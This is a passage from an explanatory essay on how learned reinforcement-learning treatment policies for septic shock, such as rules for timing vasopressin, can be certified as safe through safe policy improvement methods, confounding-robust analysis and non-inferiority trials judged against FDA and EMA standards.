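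That evidence comes from the same records as the original claim and could be confounded in the same way, since clinicians may start the drug earliest in the patients who worry them most. The difference in timing was also small. Lesnick reports that the rule would have started the drug a median of four hours after the onset of shock, compared with five for clinicians. These medians cover different groups of patients, but they suggest that OVISS differs from current practice mainly by treating more people.

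VASSPR makes it less likely that OVISS would save many lives, though it doesn't rule out a benefit. Before the trial, supporters could argue that starting earlier is generally better, and a randomised subgroup gave some evidence for this. The remaining claim, that the model can identify the right hour for each patient, is supported only by confounded records. Under the cautious approach, a hospital should leave the timing of vasopressin to clinicians for now. If starting early brings no benefit, giving the drug to almost everyone would add cost and possibly cause some cases of cardiogenic shock.

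### Which trial would settle it

Researchers could learn more from VASSPR without enrolling more patients. Both strategies prescribe the same care until a patient's norepinephrine dose reaches 0.1. At that point, an analyst could calculate whether OVISS would recommend starting vasopressin or waiting, then compare the two strategies separately among the patients in each category. Both comparisons would still be randomised. If the rule works, the early strategy should do better among patients for whom OVISS recommends starting at once, and the late strategy should do better among the rest. But with about 2,800 patients split between the categories, the analysis could detect only large differences.

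A decisive trial would assign patients to OVISS's recommendations, a fixed low threshold, or usual care. Comparing OVISS with usual care would show whether patients benefit from the rule. Comparing it with the fixed threshold would show whether any benefit comes from the model's choice of timing. If the fixed threshold worked as well, a hospital could put that number in an order set and would not need the model. The trial would need about 3,750 patients in each group, or more than 11,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 30%.

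That is nearly three times the size of VASSPR, which took 18 months in one health system, so the trial would probably need a network of hospitals. Some of the necessary software already exists. *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic in which software in the electronic health record randomises individual patients to an early or a standard start, based on their norepinephrine dose. The pilot's planned enrolment of 300 is too small to measure an effect on survival, but similar software could deliver a learned rule's recommendations.

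## Certifying a policy in some patient states and deferring in the rest

Even a trial large enough to settle the average effect of OVISS would probably be too small to test the rule in each patient state separately. Researchers have therefore used existing data to look for better policies. Their methods, called safe policy improvement, change a baseline policy only where the new one is at least as good with a stated probability.

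### What a certificate can promise

A certificate can cover the average over all patients, the average in each patient state, or every individual patient. In the invented hospital with states A, B and C, the learned policy did better than the standard of care on average but worse in state C, while the combined policy did no worse in any state.

Data can almost never show that a policy is no worse for any patient. In state B, the learned policy reduced deaths from 30 to 24 in every 100 patients. It may have saved six patients and harmed nobody, or it may have saved all 30 who would have died under standard care and killed 24 who would have lived. A randomised trial could not distinguish these possibilities, because each patient gets only one of the two treatments.

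Guaranteeing that a policy beats the standard of care on average across all patients takes the least data. A guarantee for one state requires enough patients in that state, and its strength depends on how the analyst defines states. If a state includes patients with and without heart failure, the policy can be certified there even if it harms those with heart failure, as long as the others' gains outweigh the harm. Splitting the state by heart failure status would prevent this but leave fewer patients for testing the policy in each group.

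### Why safe departures add up

Standard care here means clinicians' observed practice. A policy that makes many departures from it may not be safe, even if each departure is safe by itself, because each one changes which states patients reach next.

Let V(s) be the average outcome from state s under standard care, and let Q(s, a) be the average outcome if a patient in state s gets treatment a now and standard care afterwards. (The Q in Q-learning instead assumes the best available treatment afterwards.) The combined policy gives treatment a only where Q(s, a) is at least V(s), and defers to standard care everywhere else. Let W(s) be the average outcome from state s under this combined policy.

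At the last decision, W(s) equals Q(s, a) where the policy acts and V(s) where it defers, so it is never below V(s). One decision earlier, the patient will move to some next state s′, and W(s′) is at least V(s′) whichever state that is. Where the policy acts, this gives:

W(s) = average of W(s′) after a ≥ average of V(s′) after a = Q(s, a) ≥ V(s)

Where the policy defers, the same argument applies to the treatments clinicians choose. Repeating this step backward to the first decision shows that the combined policy is no worse than standard care in any state. States reached after the policy departs from standard care need no certificates of their own, because deferring there provides the standard care already assumed in Q. But the argument requires V(s′) to be the same however the patient reached s′.

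In the invented hospital with two decisions, three treatments have a higher value than standard care:

| Patient state | Treatment | Survival with this treatment, then standard care | Survival under standard care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fluid | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| Low pressure after fluid | More norepinephrine | 55% | 53.75% |
| Low pressure after vasopressin | Fluid | 70% | 54% |

A policy that makes all three departures starts everyone on fluid and then gives norepinephrine if pressure stays low. Survival is 76%, above the 74.8% under standard care, as the result requires. But survival would be 76.8% if the policy left the first decision to clinicians, because they would start one patient in five on vasopressin, and some of those patients would reach the state where the policy helps most. A departure can therefore be safe compared with standard care and still reduce the value of the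 combined policy.

A second round of comparisons can correct this. With the 76.8% policy as the new baseline, starting with vasopressin passes because its value is 80%. Two rounds are therefore enough to find the best regime, but each round needs its own evidence.

### Estimation error and repeated tests

The proof uses true values, but an analyst has only estimates. Suppose a treatment lowers survival from 70% to 68%, and the records contain 200 patients for each option. Estimated survival would be higher with the harmful treatment about a third of the time. If the analyst required the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for the difference in survival to be above zero, the harmful treatment would be approved about 2% of the time.

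Testing many states again lets some treatments pass by chance. If 100 treatments are exactly as good as standard care, about five will pass. The usual remedy divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false approval below 5%. Showing the fall in deaths from 30% to 24% in state B took about 860 patients in each group. With 100 comparisons it would take about 1,860, and with 10,000 about 3,000. Large states have enough patients for this correction, but most states in hospital records don't have even the original 860.

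Skipping the correction can lead to choosing a harmful policy. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) simulated a treatment that was slightly harmful on average at every value of a patient's score on some measure, then looked for a cut-off above which to give it. More than 80% of the time, choosing the cut-off with the largest estimated gain produced a policy worse than treating nobody.

Errors also add up over a stay, because the combined policy's gain over standard care is the sum of Q minus V across its departures, averaged over the patients it treats. In the invented hospital, starting everyone on fluid adds 0.7 points, and giving norepinephrine to the 40% whose pressure stays low adds 0.4 × 1.25, or 0.5. Together they add 1.2 points, the difference between 76% and 74.8%. Losses add up the same way, so if each departure might actually lose one point, ten departures in a stay might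 lose ten.

### Testing whole policies

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) avoids the problem of searching by using a small part of the data to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it. The test uses importance sampling to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value. The candidate replaces the baseline only if this bound is above the baseline's value. The guarantee covers only the average, and it assumes overlap and no unmeasured confounding.

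*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) applied a version of this method to 20,954 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using the AI Clinician's set-up, in which survival scores +100 and death −100. With survival as the only objective and a permitted error rate of 10%, the method returned a policy that scored 65.95, the same as the clinicians, so it apparently kept standard care everywhere. With one of two estimators, it accepted a different policy once the permitted error rate reached 90%.

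When the objective also penalised rare treatments, the method accepted a policy scoring 86.4 at the 10% error rate, probably because that policy overlapped more with the records. Even without discounting, that score would mean that fewer than 7% of patients died, when 13.8% actually did. As with the AI Clinician, halving deaths is too large a gain to believe, and the lower confidence bound accounted for chance but not for confounding.

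A single candidate policy chosen from a small sample will often fail its test even when better policies exist, so Cho and colleagues test several at once. Their method, CSPI-MT, uses 20% of the data to choose promising cut-offs on a score and the other 80% to calculate lower bounds that hold for all of them together. Policies with neighbouring cut-offs treat mostly the same people, so their estimates are correlated and the correction for multiple testing can be smaller than usual.

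At a 5% error rate, Cho and colleagues' method approved a new cut-off more than twice as often as a t-test version of the Thomas method in two simulations. It did so about 50% more often in data on 33,797 unemployed people from a French trial of job counselling, where the score was age. A stricter version of the Thomas method, whose bounds hold for any sample size, never approved a new cut-off, although at least half of the candidates were improvements.

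CSPI-MT's guarantee also applies only on average, and it requires large samples, overlap and no unmeasured confounding. But two cut-off policies differ only in how they treat people between the two cut-offs, so certifying that one is better also shows that this group benefits on average. Starting vasopressin at a particular norepinephrine dose is a cut-off policy too, but clinicians decide whether to start it every hour, and CSPI-MT handles only one decision per person.

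### Copying the baseline where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019), or SPIBB, takes a more local approach. The analyst sets a minimum number of observations for each combination of patient state and treatment. If a combination has fewer, the new policy gives that treatment in that state exactly as often as the baseline did. The new policy can change how often it gives the other treatments.

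Suppose clinicians in one patient state gave fluid to 70% of patients, a vasopressor to 25% and both to 5%, and that too few patients got both to judge the combination reliably. SPIBB would keep giving both to 5% of patients and give the other 95% whichever of fluid and vasopressor scored higher. That works for software that makes every decision itself, but at the bedside it would mean recommending the little-tested combination for one patient in 20, chosen at random.

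The guarantee limits how much worse than the baseline the new policy can be. It consists of an error term minus the policy's estimated gain. With S states, A treatments, at least N observations of each combination it may change, discount factor γ and error rate δ, the error term is:

[4 × Vmax / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × log(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)]

Vmax is the largest possible value. With the AI Clinician's 750 states, 25 treatments and discount factor of 0.99, and an error rate of 5%, this term would fall even to Vmax only if N were about 170 million, hundreds of times the number of four-hour blocks in all its training records. The formula therefore rules out nothing at realistic sample sizes, and the case for SPIBB rests on its performance in simulations.

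In those simulations it does well, at least when the baseline is known. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, studied what happens when an analyst has to estimate the baseline from records, as a hospital would. They trained policies to steer a simulated helicopter from 1,000 different sets of records of each size:

| Method | Beat the true baseline, 3,000 recorded steps | Beat the true baseline, 10,000 recorded steps |
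|---|---|---|
| SPIBB with the true baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB with a baseline estimated by a neural network | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Ordinary deep reinforcement learning | 0.1% | 7.6% |

Estimating the baseline adds a second error term to the guarantee. Neither raising the minimum number of observations nor measuring the same patients more often reduces this term, because it depends on the number of trajectories. A policy that defers does not need the estimate when in use, because clinicians provide the standard care themselves.

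Satija and colleagues extended SPIBB to several objectives and required the new policy to match clinicians on each. On the sepsis records, they penalized any treatment that clinicians had chosen fewer than ten times in the patient's state. They then examined the two policies that differed most from clinicians' practice. One aimed at both survival and common treatments, and the other only at common treatments.

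| Policy | How often clinicians had given the recommended treatment in that state | Average observations per state | States with a vasopressor recommended, of 722 where clinicians usually gave none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3% | 5.3 | 562 |
| Constrained, both objectives | 24.8% | 61.0 | 93 |
| Constrained, common treatments only | 23.4% | 56.1 | 134 |
| Clinicians' most common treatment | 51.4% | 138.2 | 0 |

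A typical recommendation from ordinary reinforcement learning was thus based on about five observations. The constrained policies recommended treatments supported by roughly ten times as much evidence.

The certificate contributed little to this improvement. Satija and colleagues set the permitted error probability to 1 in this experiment, which makes the formal guarantee vacuous, and tuned a limit on departures instead. The two policies' scores match those for one of the loosest limits they tried, so most of the improvement probably came from the penalty for rare treatments.

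### Acting only at decision points

*Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave recommendations only where clinicians had treated similar patients differently. The study used records from 11,739 intensive-care patients with low blood pressure and allowed four options: fluid, a vasopressor, both or neither. An option counted as available if at least 20 similar cases had received it, and a patient with two or more available options was at a decision point. The team grouped these points into 33 regions, few enough for clinicians to inspect one by one.

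This greatly reduced the loss of data in off-policy evaluation. The 3,914 test patients gave an effective sample size of about 1,900, whereas only 25 of Gottesman and colleagues' 3,855 test patients had counted at all in the evaluation of their learned policy. Leaving most care unchanged, using four treatments instead of 25, and capping large weights all helped.

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, turned the idea into an algorithm with a guarantee, Decision Points RL. In state s, treatment a qualifies if:

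n(s, a) ≥ N and estimated Q(s, a) ≥ estimated V(s)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times clinicians gave treatment a in state s, and N is a threshold the analyst chooses. If no treatment qualifies, the algorithm outputs DEFER. If several do, one version of the algorithm plans over later decision points, and a simpler version for continuous measurements picks the treatment with the highest estimate.

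The rule has no safety margin, since an estimated advantage of zero is enough. The guarantee therefore limits the loss without excluding one. If C combinations of state and treatment meet the threshold, then with probability 1 − δ no departure has a true Q below V by more than:

Vmax × √[log(C/δ) / N]

Suppose survival counts as 1 and death as 0, 100 combinations meet a threshold of 50, and δ is 5%. Each departure could then lower survival by up to 39 percentage points. Reducing that limit to one point would take about 76,000 observations of every combination. The formula still requires far less data than SPIBB's because it counts only combinations with enough data, not every possible state. With 1,000 qualifying combinations and a discount factor of 0.99, reducing the total error to Vmax would require an N of about 99,000 instead of 170 million.

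Sharma and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a simulated grid of 100 positions, with records from an expert who was careless at a few positions. A higher threshold lowered average performance but made bad outcomes less severe. The algorithm did not need to know the expert's policy, whereas SPIBB's worst results deteriorated when it had to estimate that policy.

Decision Points RL was trained on data from 500 intensive-care patients with low blood pressure and could choose among 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. With a threshold of 50 similar cases, it deferred more than 95% of the time. Each patient had about 58 decisions, so a clinician would see fewer than three recommendations per stay and could review each one. Decision Points RL was the only method in the comparison with a higher estimated value than clinicians' practice.

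That estimate came from doubly robust evaluation on 1,000 test patients, so it has the usual weaknesses. The guarantee assumes that each patient contributes at most one similar case, but Sharma and colleagues counted every similar case from each patient, so the 50 cases behind a recommendation might come from far fewer than 50 patients.

### Learning when to abstain

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, decide where to defer by comparing policies rather than counting observations. They use half of the data to find the policy with the highest estimated value and all the policies whose estimates are nearly as high. If these policies assign a patient different treatments, the data do not show which treatment is better, so the final policy may abstain. They use the other half of the data to decide which abstentions to keep.

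Abstaining is scored as the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus, and a larger bonus leads to more abstention. With the bonus included, ten times as many patients reduce the bound on the policy's shortfall from the best available policy roughly tenfold, compared with about threefold for ordinary methods. The theory covers a single choice between two treatments and assumes overlap and no unmeasured confounding.

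To improve on a baseline safely, Sawarni and colleagues replace each abstention with the baseline's treatment and test the combined policy on separate data. They try five bonuses for abstaining, from 0 to 0.2 for outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, and split the permitted error rate equally among them. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the method chose a policy worse than the baseline no more than 5% of the time, as intended. With at least 1,000 people, it found improvements more often than its competitors, but with 500 or fewer, testing the policy with the highest estimated value worked better. The method certifies only the combined policy's average value, so the learned policy could still be harmful in one of the states where it acts.

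### A hidden bedside sign

All of these methods place more confidence in estimates based on more observations. Suppose 10,000 patients share one state, and 3,000 of them have cold, mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that clinicians can see but nobody records. Patients with the sign do better with a vasopressor, and the others do better with fluid alone. Clinicians mostly treat them accordingly.

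| Patients | Fluid alone | Died | Vasopressor | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sign | 5,600 | 560 (10%) | 1,400 | 168 (12%) |
| With the sign | 300 | 150 (50%) | 2,700 | 1,080 (40%) |
| All, as recorded | 5,900 | 710 (12.0%) | 4,100 | 1,248 (30.4%) |

If everyone got fluid alone, 22.0% would die, compared with 19.6% under standard care, or 2.4 more deaths per 100 patients. An analyst who sees only the last row would instead estimate that 12.0% die with fluid alone, an apparent advantage of 7.5 points. With that advantage and 5,900 observations, fluid alone would pass the Decision Points RL rule at almost any threshold and be certified, and a confidence interval would also exclude harm.

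Looking for decision points may even make such false certificates more likely, because hidden signs are one reason clinicians treat apparently similar patients differently. Having clinicians inspect the recommendations offers some protection. Zhang and colleagues showed clinicians the recommendation for each region, and the clinicians could suggest whether it made sense or might result from confounding. In this example, a bedside nurse could probably explain, if asked, why 41% of patients had received a vasopressor.

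### Allowing for limited confounding

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) replaces the assumption of no unmeasured confounding with a limit on how strong that confounding can be. The analyst chooses a factor, such as 2, and assumes that hidden variables change a patient's odds of getting a treatment by at most that factor, compared with other patients who have the same record. The data are then consistent with many true values for a policy. The method selects the policy whose worst case compares best with the baseline, and keeps the baseline if no change is safe in the worst case.

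A simplified version of the calculation can account for the hidden sign. With a limit of 2, the 4,100 patients who got a vasopressor could have died at up to 24% if given fluid instead, twice the recorded rate for fluid. The worst case for giving everyone fluid is then 0.59 × 12% + 0.41 × 24%, or about 17%, which is still below 19.6%, so the policy would give everyone fluid. With a limit of 3, the worst case is about 22%, and the policy would keep standard care. The mottled skin in the example changes the odds of getting fluid about 13-fold, so a certificate based on a limit of 2 would be false.

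The analyst can't determine the right limit from the records. One option is to measure how strongly recorded factors such as lactate affect the choice of treatment and assume no hidden factor affects it more. Clinicians could object that some bedside signs matter much more than lactate. With a high limit, the certificate is more believable but covers fewer changes. Kallus and Zhou tested their method on observational data about hormone therapy and could check the results against a randomised trial.

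*Estimating and Improving Dynamic Treatment Regimes with a Time-Varying Instrumental Variable* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) instead uses an instrumental variable, which influences which treatment a patient gets, is unrelated to hidden factors, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose the doctors on duty in certain weeks happen to favour vasopressors. In those weeks, 95% of patients in a given state get one, and 74% of all patients in that state both get one and survive. If every patient in that state had received a vasopressor, between 74% and 79% would have survived, depending on what would have happened to the remaining 5%.

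If survival under standard care is 72%, giving everyone a vasopressor is an improvement even at the low end of its possible survival range, whatever the doctors saw at the bedside. Chen and Zhang apply this reasoning to a series of decisions, working backward from the last, and depart from a baseline regime only where the range of possible effects supports it. The improved regime is guaranteed to be no worse than the baseline if the instrument is valid and the estimates are accurate. In their medical example, the instrument was how much farther a mother lived from a hospital with a high-level neonatal unit than from one without.

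Valid instruments are hard to find. Doctors who favour vasopressors may also give antibiotics sooner, which could explain the better survival in their weeks. Even a valid instrument gives wide ranges if it is weak. If only 60% of patients got a vasopressor in those weeks, the range would be 40 points wide and would rarely support a change. The monthly thresholds in VASSPR would make a better instrument for the timing of vasopressin, because a computer assigned them at random.

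### Departures that lead into uncertified states

By the proof above, the policy needs only clinicians' usual care in a state where it defers. But the proof holds only if a state has the same value however the patient reached it, and that may not be true for the woman who starts vasopressin early in state B and then moves into state C.

Suppose 60% of state B patients move to state A after early vasopressin and 40% move to state C. Under standard care, 10% of patients in state A die and 50% in state C. Combining these rates gives an estimated death rate of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50%, or 26%, which is four points below the 30% for standard care in state B. But if 65% of the patients who reach state C after early vasopressin die there, the true rate is 32%, so early vasopressin raises the death rate by two points.

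An analyst can avoid this mistake by following patients who got early vasopressin in state B to the end of their stays and counting how many died. Sharma and colleagues estimate Q this way when deciding which treatments qualify. The AI Clinician and SPIBB instead calculate values from the transitions between states, so they rely on each state containing everything important about the patient's past.

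Following patients to the end also helps identify good treatments that lead patients into many different rare states. In one of Sharma and colleagues' simulations, the best action led to many states that each appeared rarely in the data but had good outcomes. A pessimistic algorithm failed to learn that the action was best because it lowered the value of rarely seen states, even though the data included enough observations of the action itself to evaluate it.

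Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, take the opposite approach and restrict a sepsis policy to both the states and the treatments that the records cover, since ordinary treatments can still lead a patient into unusual states. They guarantee that, with high probability, the policy stays within the covered region for a set number of steps. They report an estimated 78% reduction in mortality, which is even less plausible than the AI Clinician's result.

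Such a restriction would reject some good treatments, including the one in Sharma and colleagues' simulation. It is unnecessary when a policy departs from standard care once and clinicians then treat the patient as they have treated similar patients before. It is more useful when a policy departs several times in a row, because the records may contain hardly anyone who received that whole sequence.

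### Why a policy defers

Decision Points RL defers in a state when the treatments with better results were too rare there to meet its threshold. V is the average outcome over all the treatments clinicians gave in that state, so at least one treatment must have an estimated Q at or above V. The rule can therefore hardly ever detect that clinicians do better, and its deferral rate of more than 95% for low blood pressure mostly reflects a lack of data.

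Clinicians can still do better than any fixed treatment if they use information that the record lacks. In the mottled-skin example, 19.6% of patients died under clinicians' care, compared with 22.0% if everyone got fluid and 20.4% if everyone got a vasopressor. Analysing those records alone could not establish that clinicians did better, because fluid appeared to be much better than either a vasopressor or clinicians' care. A trial could establish it by randomising patients in that state to the recommended treatment or their clinicians' choice.

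Sawarni and colleagues' algorithm abstains when the data do not settle which treatment to choose. Every abstention is credited with the average value of the two treatments plus the same bonus, whether an expert or a beginner takes over, so the decision to abstain does not account for clinicians' skill either. Only the final test compares the result with the actual baseline.

A hospital should respond differently depending on why the policy deferred. If there were too few patients, more records or a trial might justify a recommendation. If two treatments are almost equally good, more data would make little difference to patients, and the hospital could choose the cheaper one. If clinicians rely on a sign that nobody records, the hospital could start recording it so that a later version of the policy could use it.

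## Non-inferiority: showing that a policy is not unacceptably worse

A hospital that wants to use the cheaper of two treatments needs evidence that patients will do about as well on it. It needs the same evidence for a learned policy that saves staff time but isn't expected to save lives. A non-inferiority trial can provide this evidence. Researchers agree in advance on the largest loss of benefit they will tolerate, called the non-inferiority margin, and then test whether the data rule out a loss that large.

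### What a confidence interval can show

Suppose a trial compares a learned policy with standard care, meaning current practice in the trial hospitals. The non-inferiority margin is two extra deaths per 100 patients. The result is a 95% interval for mortality under the policy minus mortality under standard care, so negative numbers favour the policy.

| 95% interval for extra deaths per 100 patients | Conclusion with a margin of 2 |
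|---|---|
| −5 to −1 | Superior |
| −4 to 1 | Non-inferior, but not shown to be superior |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | Equivalent |
| 0.2 to 1.8 | Non-inferior, although worse |
| −1 to 5 | Inconclusive |
| 3 to 7 | Worse by more than the margin |

A policy is superior if the whole interval is below zero, equivalent if both ends are within the margin, and non-inferior if the harmful end is within the margin. A much better policy therefore also counts as non-inferior. In a large trial, a policy can be clearly worse than the standard of care and still count as non-inferior. This would happen with 20,000 patients in each group and mortality of 21% under the policy against 20% under the standard of care.

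The fifth interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but it also includes five extra deaths per 100 patients. A small trial will often give a result like this even when one treatment is much worse. If each group had 100 patients and 30 of them died, the interval would run from about 13 fewer deaths per 100 to 13 more. The difference in deaths in ARISE FLUIDS was not significant either, but its interval runs from about 2.6 percentage points of benefit to 6.6 of harm with earlier vasopressors. That result could not support a claim of non-inferiority with a two-point margin.

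With a margin of zero, a non-inferiority test is the same as a superiority test. Certifying that a policy is no worse than standard care, with no loss allowed, therefore takes as much evidence as showing that it is better. Certificates that need less evidence contain a margin, even if it isn't labeled as one. In the earlier example with a threshold of 50 similar cases, the guarantee for Decision Points RL allowed a loss of up to 39 points in survival, a wider margin than any trial committee would accept.

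### How regulators set a margin

Drug companies mostly use non-inferiority trials when an effective treatment exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They compare the new drug with the established one and infer whether the new drug would have beaten a placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines two quantities for these trials. M1 is the whole effect that the established drug is assumed to have in the new trial. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect. M2 can never be larger than M1, because a drug that was worse than the established one by more than M1 might have no effect at all.

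The approval of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, illustrates the calculation. In pooled placebo-controlled trials, the older drug streptokinase had reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1.

M1 = 2.1 points

M2 = half of M1 = 1.05 points

The INJECT trial then ruled out an increase in mortality of 1.05 percentage points compared with streptokinase, and the FDA approved reteplase. Trials of heart drugs usually set the margin so that the new drug must keep at least half of the established effect, partly because a stricter margin would often make the trial too large to run. Antibiotic trials commonly use margins of 10 to 15 percentage points, since antibiotics tend to have very large effects compared with no treatment.

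This calculation assumes that the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones (the constancy assumption). Better background care can make this assumption false. For example, ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the drugs of the time. The FDA points out that patients now also take newer drugs, so the benefit of adding an ACE inhibitor may have changed.

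Mortality among heart attack patients on placebo was also falling, so a margin in percentage points would have become too generous. The agency therefore used relative risks for tenecteplase, another clot-dissolving drug. The established drug, alteplase, reduced the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo, a reduction of 0.22. To keep half of that reduction, tenecteplase had to lower the risk to at most 0.89 times the risk on placebo. The margin for the relative risk of death on tenecteplase compared with alteplase was therefore 0.89/0.78, or 1.14. The trial's upper bound was 1.104, which was within the margin.

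A trial also needs assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. According to ICH E10, an international guideline on choosing control groups that the FDA has issued as its own guidance, earlier trials of similar design must have reliably detected the established drug's effect, and the new trial must be run well enough to detect it too. Effective drugs for depression often fail to beat placebo in trials, so if two of them give similar results, neither may have worked in that trial.

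Regulators have recently revisited these rules without changing their logic. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft issued in June, still refers to the 2016 guidance. Under the draft, non-inferiority designs are credible when the established drug has had a large and consistent effect in similar patients. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has drafted *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) to replace its guidelines from 2000 and 2005, and consultation closed in May 2026. The EMA draft separates showing that a drug beats placebo from showing that it is not unacceptably worse than its comparator. For the second aim, researchers must justify the margin by explaining why the remaining loss would be acceptable to patients, as well as by keeping a fixed share of the comparator's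 effect.

A trial of a learned policy usually has that second aim, since no hospital is choosing between the policy and no care. M1 still matters because, if the timing of vasopressin makes no difference to survival, a policy that started it at a random hour would also be non-inferior. For a policy that decides when to start vasopressin, the nearest equivalent of M1 is the effect of vasopressin itself. The pooled results of earlier trials did not rule out that vasopressin has no effect on deaths, so the cautious estimate of M1 is zero, and the calculation used for reteplase would leave no room for a margin.

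### How poor adherence makes treatments look alike

Mistakes such as giving patients the wrong treatment usually make a real benefit harder to detect in a superiority trial, but they can help a worse treatment pass a non-inferiority trial.

Suppose a learned policy raises mortality in some patient state from 30% to 34% when clinicians follow it, and the non-inferiority margin is three percentage points. The policy would wrongly pass a trial with about 3,700 patients in each group only about 0.2% of the time. If clinicians override the policy for 40% of patients, and those patients do as well as they would have under usual care, the difference in mortality between the groups shrinks to 2.4 points, which is inside the margin, and the chance of passing rises to about 8%.

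This is arguably the right answer, because a hospital would also use the policy with overrides, but the finding would hold only as long as clinicians kept overriding the policy as often. If they came to trust it and overrode it for only 10% of patients, the loss would be 3.6 points.

The usual analysis counts every patient in their assigned group, whatever treatment they got. According to the FDA, this is cautious in superiority trials but can lead to a false finding of non-inferiority. Leaving out patients whose clinicians overrode the policy is a poor solution because clinicians probably override it for unusual or very sick patients, and removing them from only one group makes the groups less comparable. The EMA advises against routinely excluding such patients. It also says that when patients switch to the other group's treatment, the analysis should not simply use their outcomes as if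 the switch did not matter.

Other treatments can also hide a difference. If a policy gave too little vasopressor, clinicians might rescue its patients with extra fluid, and mortality could be similar in both groups. Clinicians who treat patients in both groups may also learn the policy's treatment patterns and apply them to everyone. Randomising whole hospitals, as in VASSPR, makes this less likely but generally requires more patients.

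### Gradual erosion through successive comparators

Each non-inferiority trial allows a small loss, and these losses can accumulate if every new treatment becomes the comparator for the next. Researchers call this biocreep. Suppose 20% of patients die under standard care, and a learned policy with 21% mortality passes a trial with a margin of two percentage points. A second version is then compared with the first policy and passes with 22% mortality. After five such replacements, 25% of patients die.

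This would take some bad luck. A trial with about 6,300 patients in each group, enough for an 80% chance of passing an equally good version, would pass a version that was one percentage point worse about 28% of the time. But developers can update software much more often than companies replace a drug, so there would be more chances for a worse version to pass, and poor adherence would make that more likely.

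Testing every version against the original standard of care keeps losses from adding up unnoticed across versions. This becomes difficult once clinicians have followed a policy for years, because recorded practice then includes the policy's recommendations. A hospital could keep randomising a few patients to care without the policy, which would preserve a comparison group and keep clinicians practised at treating patients without it. But if care elsewhere has improved, the policy should be compared with that better care.

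### Standard care as a moving comparator

Standard care varies between hospitals, unlike a drug comparator such as streptokinase. For example, Ohbe and colleagues found that Japanese hospitals differed widely in how closely they followed sepsis guidelines. A policy that is non-inferior to standard care in one hospital can therefore be harmful in another.

Suppose that, in patients of the same kind, mortality under standard care is 24% in hospital X and 36% in hospital Y, and that the policy would produce 30% in both. A trial with equal numbers from each hospital would find 30% mortality under both the policy and standard care. With enough patients it would establish non-inferiority, and hospital X might then adopt a policy that causes six more deaths per 100 patients. Randomising within each hospital makes it possible to detect such differences, but few trials would have enough patients to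 measure them in every hospital.

Researchers could instead compare the policy with a fixed protocol based on current guidelines. This comparator is easier to reproduce and stops a policy from passing only because local care was poor. The EMA similarly considers the best available treatment the comparator of most interest for claims about relative efficacy. But a hospital that doesn't follow the protocol would not know how the policy compares with its own care. I would be wary of relying on a non-inferiority finding without a detailed description of what the comparison group received.

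### How an overall margin can hide harm in one state

In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, the learned policy was better than standard care on average, so a large trial would show that it was non-inferior despite the harm in state C. At the second hospital, the policy was 0.8 points worse overall, but a large enough trial with a margin of one point could still have shown that it was non-inferior.

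If a policy changes outcomes in only one state, the overall loss is the loss in that state multiplied by the state's share of patients. A one-point overall margin therefore allows a ten-point loss in a state with 10% of patients, or a 20-point loss if the policy acts on only 5% of patients. Overall non-inferiority is weak evidence for a combined policy that mostly defers to the standard of care, because such a policy could hardly fail the test.

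A separate margin for each state would prevent this, but would require a very large trial. The trial would need about 1,570 state C patients in each group to show that the policy is no more than five points worse in that state, assuming it is equally good. Finding them would take more than 31,000 admissions, so deferring in state C is far easier.

### When non-inferiority is enough

A small possible loss may be worth accepting if a policy brings another benefit. A policy that adjusted drug doses without a doctor's approval each time could free doctors for other patients, and researchers have tested learned policies for insulin dosing and pain treatment for similar reasons. A policy might also bring specialist-level decisions to hospitals that have no specialists. These hospitals would benefit from knowing that the policy is non-inferior to specialists, but they should also ask whether it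 is superior to the care their patients now receive.

The two regulators differ on whether such advantages justify a wider margin. The FDA allows one if the new product has another benefit that justifies it, such as fewer serious side effects. The EMA draft does not accept an assumed advantage as a reason to plan a trial with a wider margin, and recommends testing the advantage as a separate outcome. The European position seems better suited to learned policies, because their promised savings depend on how staff use them. Under it, a trial of a time-saving policy would need to show non-inferiority on mortality and superiority on time.

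If a policy offers no such advantage, only superiority justifies departing from standard care. Otherwise the hospital would pay for the software and risk a loss as large as the margin, with nothing in return. OVISS is one such policy, because it would give vasopressin to far more patients and so increase costs. Superiority is also the right aim when clinicians have a good reason for what they do, even if the records don't show it.

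Researchers have to choose the aim before they see the results. A trial planned for non-inferiority can then test superiority. The FDA allows this without a correction for multiple testing when there is one main outcome and one version of the treatment. The EMA draft requires researchers to plan both tests in advance. Turning a failed superiority trial into a non-inferiority trial is much harder to defend, because the researchers could pick a margin that their results already meet.

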